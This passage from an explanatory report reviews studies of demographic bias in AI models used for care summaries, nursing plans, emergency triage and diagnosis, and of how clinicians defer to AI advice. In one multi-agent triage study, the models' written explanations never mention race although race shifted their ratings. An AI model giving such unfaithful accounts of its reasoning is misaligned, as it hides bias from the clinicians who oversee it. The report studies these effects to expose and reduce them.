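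The word "text" appears so often because Gemma tended to begin a woman's summary by saying that the text described her needs, while it began a man's with the needs themselves. In a summary limited to 50 tokens, mentioning the text leaves less room for the woman's diagnoses.

The average difference is smaller than these examples suggest. Summaries of men contain one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries, and a manager who read only a handful might not notice. But the cases where a summary leaves out a broken neck matter more than the average, because a single summary can determine how soon someone gets a visit.

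Chance is unlikely to explain why Gemma's output favoured men. Rickman ran the models at their default settings, so the wording would vary between runs, but random variation should not keep favouring men. The pattern also appeared in a separate set of about 400 invented records, and Llama 3 did not show it under the same procedure. The difference arose mostly because Gemma left things out for the women, not because it made up illnesses for the men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented uses across all four models.

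Bias sometimes took the form of added detail rather than omission. BART, a model from 2019, added a sentence to one woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The man's summary had no such sentence, although his record contained the same information. The extra detail harms the woman because a reader may take her less seriously.

Software that scores tone rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. Where councils allocate care according to need, this may put women at a disadvantage, because a more negative description supports a stronger claim. In most other settings, the same difference would count as bias against men. Rickman dropped one scoring tool because it gave the original records different scores when only the person's sex changed.

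Rickman argues that a care manager who read that a man had a complex medical history, and that an otherwise identical woman lived in a town house, might act faster for the man or give him more hours of care. No care manager took part in the study, so it did not test this. An in-person assessment would correct some false impressions, but the summary may influence how soon the assessment takes place. Both main models are small and date from 2024, and the contrast between them is a good reason for a council to test whichever model it plans to use.

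### Automatic visit notes

Like Rickman's models, software that drafts visit notes from recordings has to choose what to keep and how to word it. When a caregiver is in the room, the patient and caregiver may both describe the same symptoms, so the software also has to choose whether to give one account or attribute both, which Rickman's models did not have to do. A note that omits a daughter's remark that her father has stopped eating makes his need look smaller, even if every sentence in the note is accurate.

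Rickman's results don't apply directly to recorded conversations, which are long, untidy and full of interruptions. The London records were at most 500 words long, and a social worker had already condensed each one. Rickman recommends further tests in hospitals and mental health services, where people write records differently.

The method would transfer fairly easily to transcripts. Researchers could change "her husband" to "her daughter" throughout, generate the note many times, and count how often it includes the relative's observations. They would also need to rerun unchanged transcripts to measure how much the notes vary by chance. This approach would still miss errors the software makes earlier, when it turns speech into text.

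### Nursing plans

A nursing plan is closer to actual care than a summary is, because it lists what staff should do. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient needs a drip, the nurse fails to find a vein, and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse. The team created 96 patient profiles by varying sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, and generated 100 plans for each. Two researchers then recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

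Nearly every plan included emotional support and good communication, whoever the patient was, but other themes depended on the profile. The figures below are ratios, so 1.62 means a theme was 62% more likely to appear than in plans for the comparison group.

| Patient | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | Family support (1.62), pain management (1.33) | Staff training (0.78) |
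| Rural | Family support (1.23) | Staff training (0.78) |
| Less educated | Family support (1.10) | |
| Female | Changes to surroundings (1.14) | Safety management (0.90), staff training (0.86) |
| Low income | | Changes to surroundings (0.90) |

With 100 plans per profile, chance cannot account for differences of this size. Whether they would appear in another scenario is much less certain.

Family support matters most for caregivers. The example prompt in the paper mentions no relatives, yet GPT-4 included family support more often when the patient was old, rural or less educated. That may be sensible for an older patient, but a plan that depends on relatives also gives them work, and the patient may not have any. If the patient lives alone, or their only daughter works full-time, an assessor who relied on the plan could underestimate how much paid help the patient needs.

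The safety theme is harder to interpret because precautions can protect patients or mark them as threats. The theme appeared in about 94% of plans for men and 85% of plans for women, as estimated from the overall rate and the ratio. GPT-4 may have treated an angry man as more dangerous than an angry woman.

Two experienced heart nurses also rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. They scored men's plans 0.34 points higher for safety than women's, the largest safety gap in the study. The abstract omits this result but reports that urban patients' plans scored 0.09 points lower than rural patients' plans. The paper concludes that socially advantaged groups received less safe plans, which is hard to reconcile with the result for men. Other gaps favoured poorer patients. For example, plans for people on low incomes scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than those for people on middle incomes.

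The average safety score was 4.55, so the nurses rated most plans highly for both sexes. Bai and colleagues don't mention hiding the patients' details from the nurses, so the nurses' own expectations could have influenced the ratings. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the study did not test whether a nurse working from a woman's plan would have left out a precaution that a man's plan included.

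## When triage, diagnosis and treatment advice change with the patient's identity

Language models can advise on how soon a doctor should see a patient, what is wrong, and which tests and treatment to give. In many experiments, this advice changes when researchers alter only the patient's race, sex, income or housing. But a group that gets faster care in one experiment may get slower care or fewer tests in another.

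### A thousand emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, published one of the largest experiments in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases and, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that half the cases came from real patients and the team invented the rest. Each case had 32 versions, 31 that gave the patient a social identity and one that gave none.

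The team compared the models' advice with doctors' judgements and with each model's answer to the unlabelled version of the case. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), which summarises the published abstract, reports that the models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the cases called for. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and often basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

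A ratio of six or seven is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 2% of the patients needed an assessment, the models recommended it for 12% to 14%, but if 14% needed one, they recommended it for 84% to 98%. Some of the difference from the unlabelled version may come from adding any label at all, as Aljohani and colleagues found in their triage audit. That can't explain the gap in scans between rich and poor patients, since both had labels.

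Extra care does not always benefit the patient. Giving a man with a broken wrist a mental health assessment because he is gay takes up his time and treats his sexuality as a symptom.

### A different diagnosis for the same headache

The clearest attempt to explain such a difference is *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), which tested a single complaint. It described a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, varying only the patient's age and sex. Three models answered 30 times for each version, choosing between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table gives the share of answers recommending the emergency room.

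| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone, between 7 and 9 out of 10. Wong attributes the gap to diagnostic substitution, in which a patient's identity changes the model's diagnosis, which then determines the urgency. For young women, the models settled on idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure inside the skull with no tumour or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, the models more often listed a tumour as a possible cause.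 The gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare in both sexes, which supports Wong's explanation.

Mentions of a tumour or other mass did not consistently match emergency referrals. Claude listed a mass in 96.7% of its answers about 25-year-old men, the same share that it sent to the emergency room. But it mentioned IIH in all of those answers too, so the men got a longer list of possible causes rather than a different one. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women but sent none of them to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned one for only a third of the 25-year-old men but sent two-thirds of them. Among 30 women aged 38, Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 and sent all 30. Wong counted these mentions by keyword, which cannot distinguish a suspected tumour from one mentioned only to be ruled out.

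Wong observed that diagnosis and urgency changed together but did not test whether one caused the other. Wong's answer format lists the diagnosis before the action, so the diagnosis could influence the action. A simple test would be to ask for the action first.

The experiment used one description of one complaint, and no doctors answered the same question, so it doesn't establish how many of these patients belonged in an emergency room. Many answers that recommended an ordinary appointment for women also called for "urgent evaluation", so the practical gap is smaller than it appears in the table. Even so, IIH can permanently damage eyesight, and Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whichever cause is more likely.

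### When identity should change the advice

A model that ranks idiopathic intracranial hypertension first for a young woman is right about the probabilities. But if it also uses the most likely diagnosis to set the urgency, it may underestimate how soon she needs care, because the reason to hurry is often a less likely but more dangerous diagnosis.

Suppose that scanning a patient who has a tumour brings a benefit $B$, and scanning a patient who doesn't brings a harm $H$, from radiation, cost or a false alarm. If the chance of a tumour is $p$, a scan is worth doing when $pB > (1-p)H$, which means when $p$ exceeds

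$$p^* = \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold for scanning is 1%. Suppose a young woman with these symptoms has a 2% chance of a tumour and a young man has a 5% chance. Both are above the threshold, so both need the scan, even though their risks differ.

The figure for women could be lower even if they have as many tumours as men. Suppose equally large populations of young men and young women each include 50 people whose headaches come from a tumour. If 1,000 of the men have these symptoms, the chance of a tumour among them is 5%. If IIH raises the number of women with the same symptoms to 2,500, their chance is 2%. A model that recommended scans only for the men would miss 50 tumours in women, as many as the scans would find in men.

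Identity should change the advice when the two patients' chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If a riskier test is worth doing only above a 3% chance, the man should have it and the woman should not, unless an eye examination or another result raises her chance enough. Identity matters least when a test is safe and the disease is deadly, because the threshold is so low that most patients with the symptoms exceed it. Estimates near a threshold also need care. If doctors have overlooked tumours in women who seemed to have IIH, the recorded 2% is too low.

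Such adjustments are harder to justify in emergency triage. The Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that most American hospitals use, has no explicit rules for race or sex. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* therefore counts it as bias whenever a model's rating changes with the patient's race or sex, though it acknowledges that sex can sometimes justify a different decision.

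Age is a more legitimate consideration than race, but a model can still give it too much weight. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* describes a test in which a model compared pairs of children and picked the more urgent case. In pairs of an infant and an adolescent, the model was right nearly 90% of the time when the infant was more urgent, but only half the time when the adolescent was.

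Asking a model whether the patient's sex matters is an unreliable safeguard. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told six models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unstated sex, and gave them 117 diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal. Every model's diagnoses were right in all three roles or wrong in all three in more than 91% of cases. But when judging whether the patient's sex was relevant, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all three roles in only 59% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81%. Only GPT-4.1 exceeded 90%. Some answers were also illogical. For infectious diseases, GPT-4.1, acting as a doctor of unstated sex, called the patient's sex necessary to the diagnosis in 40% of cases but relevant in only 20%, although these percentages suggest that there were very few infectious disease cases.

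### Clear and ambiguous cases

Identity has more influence when the symptoms leave room for doubt. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* tests this with 1,152 vignettes, half describing unmistakable anorexia and half describing vaguer signs. A clear case might mention counting every calorie and fear of gaining weight despite medical warnings. An ambiguous one might mention a poor appetite and social withdrawal after a stressful event, which could equally suggest depression. The researchers varied the opening description of the patient and kept the text after it the same.

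Ten models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, regardless of the patient's identity. In ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it 23.6% of the time on average, and their diagnoses varied greatly with identity. The odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients. Asian patients had 2.9 times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis.

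The abstract describes the result for Black patients as "over 6 times more likely", which overstates it, because the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If the models diagnosed depression in 10% of White patients, odds 6.1 times as high would mean a diagnosis for 40% of Black patients, which is four times the rate. If the rate for White patients were 30%, the rate for Black patients would be 72%, or 2.4 times as high. Either gap would still be large enough to send many patients to the wrong treatment.

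The results only partly match how doctors have tended to see anorexia, as an illness of White, affluent girls, which has led them to miss it in men and minorities. The higher rate of depression diagnoses for Black and Latino patients fits this pattern. But Asian patients had a higher rate of anorexia diagnoses, and women had only 0.43 times men's odds of an anorexia diagnosis, both of which run against it.

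In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each without a label and with each of 33 sociodemographic labels. They asked five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for 2.04 million answers. The largest differences from the unlabelled version were in referrals to mental health care, which models made less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points), homeless Black patients (9.1 points) and homeless patients in general (7.7 points). Here too, the differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

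This pattern may explain some of the reassuring results. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) reports that an open model's answers stayed stable across demographic groups on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Exam questions usually contain enough information to determine one answer. Triage happens before most tests, when a patient's case is least clear, so stable exam answers are weak evidence that triage advice would also be stable.

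### Women and men in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records from a Boston hospital's emergency department instead of the pain cases in their other audit. They gave each patient an invented first name, then copied each record with the sex switched and the name changed to match, producing 9,346 pairs. Five models rated every version on the five-level urgency scale.

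| Model | Ratings that changed with sex and name | Cases rated less urgent for the woman, per case rated less urgent for the man | Ratings that changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

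Young and Matthews included the last column to test whether hiding a patient's identity helps. It also gives a rough estimate of how much answers vary by chance, because the two versions of a case should be identical once identity is hidden. By that measure, Nemotron's 43.8% is not evidence of bias, because the model was even less consistent when the patient's identity was hidden.

With the identifying details included, DeepSeek's rating changes went against women about twice as often as against men, compared with an even split without them. On net, it rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 4 more pairs out of every 100. Its flip rate alone would suggest no effect of sex, because it changed its rating equally often with and without the details.

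The gap between women and men was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to one. This resembles hospital care, where women with heart attacks have also received slower and less thorough care than men. The age pattern differs, because young women fare worst relative to men in heart attack care, while Gemini showed no disadvantage for women under 45 and a ratio of 2.1 for women 65 and over. The gap also varied by race, with DeepSeek's ratio ranging from 1.9 for Black patients to 2.8 for Hispanic patients.

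A check against real patients' hospital admissions found almost no sign that DeepSeek underrated women. If it did, the women it placed at a given level should have been sicker than the men at that level, and the hospital should have admitted a larger share of them. At every level, the admission rates for men and women were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. This is compatible with the earlier result because the check could miss a small bias. The hospital admitted about 58% of the women DeepSeek placed at level 2 and 43% of those at level 3, so if one in ten of the women at level 3 really belonged at level 2, the women's admission rate at level 3 would rise by only about 1.5 points. Doctors' admission decisions may also be biased.

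### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, in the hope that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, examined how this affects bias. They took 120 real emergency cases, labelled the patient "White" in one version and "Black" in another, and gave each version to a team of five copies of the same model. The copies rated the urgency independently, then exchanged views over two rounds, and a final step combined their ratings. Wang and colleagues tested five models in four arrangements: every copy reading all the others, a ring, a chain, and a hub that relayed messages. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

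The average rating was more urgent for the Black versions in 57 of the 60 runs and did not differ in the other three. The direction is very consistent, but each run averages over the same 120 cases, so the 57 results are not independent. A few cases in which the label had a strong effect could shift the average in the same direction in every run.

The gaps were small, with no combination averaging more than 0.07 of a level. If every change is by one level, the typical gap of 0.044 means a net change for about one patient in 23.

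In Wang and colleagues' table, the gap averaged over all 20 combinations was 0.044 both before and after discussion, which is a problem for anyone relying on discussion to reduce bias. They emphasise that every model had some arrangement that amplified its bias, but some of the increases are tiny. When all the copies of Qwen3 could read each other, the gap went from 0.044 to 0.047, a difference of one rating in 360.

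In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the White patient, while the other two rated both the same. After one round of discussion, those two gave the same ratings as the majority. Discussion can correct one copy's odd answer, but it can't detect a tendency that most copies share, because no copy is shown the other version of the patient.

Removing every mention of race from the text used in the final step made little difference, because the copies' ratings already reflected race. In another test, the models gave written reasons for their ratings. The final rating differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

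### What other people write and say about a patient

Identity can also affect advice indirectly, through the words other people use to describe the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes on patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient, but left vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note was "insisting" on it in the altered one.

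Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a treatment from four options. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of a strong opioid. All nine recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. Even one such sentence changed decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect.

Some of Huang and colleagues' pairs differ in content as well as wording, though they attribute the change to wording alone. "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" describes more misuse than "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. The scoring also counts more treatment as better, which isn't always true of opioids. The pairs that change only a verb, such as "insisting", are better evidence of bias.

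The usual counterfactual test, which changes the word "White" to "Black" in a note, would miss this effect. Suppose a sentence expressing doubt about the patient lowers the chance of adequate pain relief from 80% to 60%, and appears in the notes of 10% of White patients and 20% of Black patients. A model that ignores race would then give adequate relief to 78% of White patients and 76% of Black patients. The test would show no gap, because the gap comes from the sentences that doctors wrote. The average difference is small, but all of the harm falls on patients whose notes contain such a sentence.

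Remarks by relatives or friends can have a similar influence. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's health tool for the public on 60 cases, each written in 16 versions. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, although the data could not exclude differences large enough to matter. But when family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A caregiver who tells the tool that her father always complains like this could delay his treatment.

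### Why the directions conflict

| Comparison | One result | A conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for low-income patients | Fewer in general emergency cases | More in dizziness cases (by 4 points) |
| Homeless patients | More urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment in general emergency cases | Fewer mental health referrals in dizziness cases |
| Urgency for women | Lower for headache at age 25 | No difference for headache at age 65 |
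| Age at which women fare worst | 25, for headache | 65 and over, for Gemini's triage ratings |
| Urgency for Black patients | Higher in teams of models | No significant effect in ChatGPT Health |

Differences between tasks are the best-supported explanation. When researchers varied how clear the case was in the eating disorder experiment, the effect of identity on the same models went from almost none to large. The complaint matters too. In the Boston cases, DeepSeek's ratio was 9.1 for chest pain but 1.5 for psychiatric problems. Diagnostic substitution would also make results differ by complaint, since a bias that depends on IIH should fade with age, while one that depends on heart disease may not.

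The conflict between the dizziness study and the general emergency study is harder to resolve because the models, cases and labels all differed. The results may conflict because the models referred unlabelled patients for mental health care at different rates. Few patients with a broken bone need such a referral, so a label can raise the rate much more easily than lower it. Dizziness sometimes comes from anxiety, so models may refer more unlabelled patients with dizziness, and a label could then lower the rate. Running both sets of cases through the same models would test this explanation.

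Results also depend on which cue reveals the patient's identity, as Tonneau and colleagues found with labels, names and dialect. Young and Matthews tested this in triage by changing the stated sex but not the name. This was enough for DeepSeek to still rate women as less urgent, by a ratio of 1.57. For Gemini the ratio fell to an even 1.00, and changing only the name gave 0.82. Gemini's bias against women appeared only when both cues changed together, so a study that used just one would have missed it. The experiment covered two models, and changing only one cue can produce odd records, such as a woman called John, which may themselves affect the rating.

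*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) is the one direct comparison of a newer model with an older one. It gave GPT-5 the same type of test as GPT-4o, with 500 emergency cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 showed no improvement and seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. It also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent while recommending fewer advanced tests for them. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a comparison of two models from one company cannot establish a trend. The Boston results show differences between models of the same period that are at least as striking.

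The remaining explanation is that post-training meant to remove prejudice against a group may over-correct and lead a model to favour it. The higher urgency for Black patients fits this, because human triage has erred the other way. Young and Matthews cite a study in which Black patients in American emergency departments got less urgent ratings and waited longer than matched White patients. Instructions against bias can have this effect, at least when given in a prompt. When Wang and colleagues told each copy to recognise and correct its own bias, the gap in favour of Black patients grew in 17 of 20 combinations, and the average gap rose from 0.044 to 0.071 of a level.

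But prompting a model is different from post-training it, and a model may instead assign higher urgency because it learned from medical text that Black patients tend to be sicker when they reach hospital. Over-correction also cannot explain the results for young women with headaches or the missing scans. Researchers could test for over-correction by giving the same triage cases to an open model before and after post-training, but none of these studies did.

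## Whether biased text changes what clinicians decide

Biased advice changes a patient's care only if someone acts on it, and in most studies no one does. A 2025 systematic review in *JAMA* by Bedi and colleagues covered 519 evaluations of language models in health care and found that 5% used data from real patient care. Even real records don't show how people react to a model. For example, Young and Matthews took their triage cases from a Boston emergency department, but no nurse or doctor acted on the models' ratings.

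### Experiments that varied who the patient was

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of biased advice in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly assigned each man's race and religion, so the same call could be about a White man for one participant and a Black man for another.

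Most participants also saw advice from GPT-2. The team had trained a biased version on 2,000 short sentences, and it recommended calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The table gives the odds ratio for clinicians calling the police, comparing the two groups of men.

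| Advice | Black men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two ratios for biased instructions were statistically significant. Clinical training gave no obvious protection, since the ratios for people without it were 1.55 and 1.72.

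The wording clearly affected whether clinicians followed the biased model. An instruction to call the police multiplied their odds of calling by 2.8, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags prevent racial bias is weaker than the abstract suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for Black men with biased flags ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions.

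Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested how physicians respond to advice that is the same for all patients. They showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They read GPT-4's advice after each of the first two answers and chatted with the model after each of the last two. Each time, they could then change their answer.

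Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points in each group. The team found no variation in GPT-4's suggestions by the patient's race or sex. The trial suggests that doctors are about equally willing to take advice on either patient, but it can't show how they would handle biased advice. With 25 doctors per group, it could also have missed a modest difference in willingness.

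Even-handed advice left the gap between the groups almost unchanged, at 16 points before the advice and 15 points after it. The gap favoured the Black woman, contrary to the result of an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

### How much of a skew gets through

Suppose clinicians follow the model in a fraction $a$ of cases, whoever the patient is, and otherwise use their own judgement. Then

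$$\text{gap in care} = (1-a)\, g_{\text{clinician}} + a\, g_{\text{model}}$$

where each $g$ is the difference between two groups in how often the clinician or the model would recommend some treatment. If the model recommends a scan 10 percentage points less often for women, and clinicians who treat the sexes equally follow it half the time, women get 5 points fewer scans. If the clinicians have the 10-point gap and the model has none, following it half the time also leaves a gap of 5 points. Deference can therefore dilute a clinician's bias as well as spread a model's.

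In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The physicians were 4.6 percentage points more accurate for light skin than for dark skin, and the gap fell to 2.9 points with help from a model designed to perform evenly across skin tones. A change that small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which a tool that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap and one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

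The formula assumes that clinicians follow good and bad advice equally often. If they can recognise biased advice, they will follow it less often, so less of the skew will reach patients.

### The case that clinicians defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an example. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them that the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists were less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller drop in accuracy with a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism.

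| Participants | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

These drops overstate the harm compared with having no advice, because correct advice also raises accuracy.

Doctors follow language models' errors too, even after training in how to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That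 group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Among 72 physicians, those who saw an accuracy estimate alongside each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendation. The physicians without the estimates apparently accepted some errors they could have caught.

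Few clinicians may be looking for bias. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians judged the cause of patients' breathing failure with help from an AI model. Their accuracy was 73% unaided and rose by 2.9 percentage points with an unbiased model (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect (*AI Consilium*, 2026). Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be biased by patient demographics (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

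### The case that clinicians catch errors

Doctors also often reject wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 65% of the time.

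That figure depended heavily on the citations. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They rated the sources after reading the model's answer, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The result is still worrying for demographic bias, because a model can support biased advice with accurate sources. For example, a model that attributes a young woman's headache to idiopathic intracranial hypertension can cite real papers showing that the condition is most common in women of her age.

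Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice barely affected the primary care physicians in their study, whereas members of the public who read a language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis became 21 points less accurate. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the study, describes expertise as a "firewall". But the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would also count as resilient. The result for the public is more informative, and it matters for caregivers, who often read a model's advice with no clinician to check it.

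Comparing doctors who use a model with the model alone is another way to assess their judgement. If they can reliably separate good advice from bad, they should do better than the model. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A patient's sex may influence people less than it influences models. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared 36 medical students with four models and found that switching or removing the patient's sex affected the students' recommendations less. Their measure, mutual information, can exaggerate this difference. It measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other, and it is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommends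 tests for 98% of patients can score at most 0.14 bits, even if it never changes an answer, while someone who recommends them for 60% can score up to 0.97 bits. The models recommended tests for nearly everyone, so their low scores may partly reflect uniform answers rather than sensitivity to the patient's sex.

Clinicians' opinions of a text are weak evidence that it is unbiased. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians saw little bias in summaries written by either AI or clinicians. But a skew between the sexes is as hard to spot in a single summary as in a single teaching case. Clinicians can also distrust AI summaries indiscriminately. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that minor perceived inaccuracies led some physicians to ignore the summaries completely.

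### Four routes from text to decision

Leaving out facts is probably one way that model-written text changes what people decide. In another part of their study, Gourabathina and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 act as a doctor and interview a second copy acting as the patient, which answered in plain language from a written case. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers. Students who read the summaries recommended care at home over 30% more often than students who read the original cases, and recommended tests, referrals or other resources about 20% less often. Models' average recommendations hardly changed when they read the same summaries, so a check that used only models would have missed the problem.

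The summary left out anything the simulated doctor never asked about, but the plainer language could also have made symptoms seem milder. This part of the study did not vary the patient's sex. Researchers have shown omissions that differ by sex in models' output, such as Gemma's care summaries, but no experiment has tested whether such an omission changes a clinician's decision.

Gemma used milder wording for women's needs, but nobody has tested whether such wording alone changes a decision. There is better evidence on stigmatising wording. *Words Matter* describes an experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which medical students and residents read about a patient with sickle cell disease. Those who read a version with biased language were less likely to recommend opioids. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that read stigmatising notes. Neither study tested stigmatising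 text that a model wrote without being told to, so the concern in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* that AI-written notes will spread such language is still conjecture.

Anchoring on a suggested diagnosis is the route with the best evidence, because trials with planted errors have shown it in practising doctors. Timing seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation before they had formed their own view, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. This measures deference only roughly, since a doctor with 11.5% accuracy would usually get the two or three cases with bad advice wrong anyway. An anchor that differs by sex, like the headache diagnosis, should work the same way, but this is an inference because the errors in these trials did not depend on who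 the patient was.

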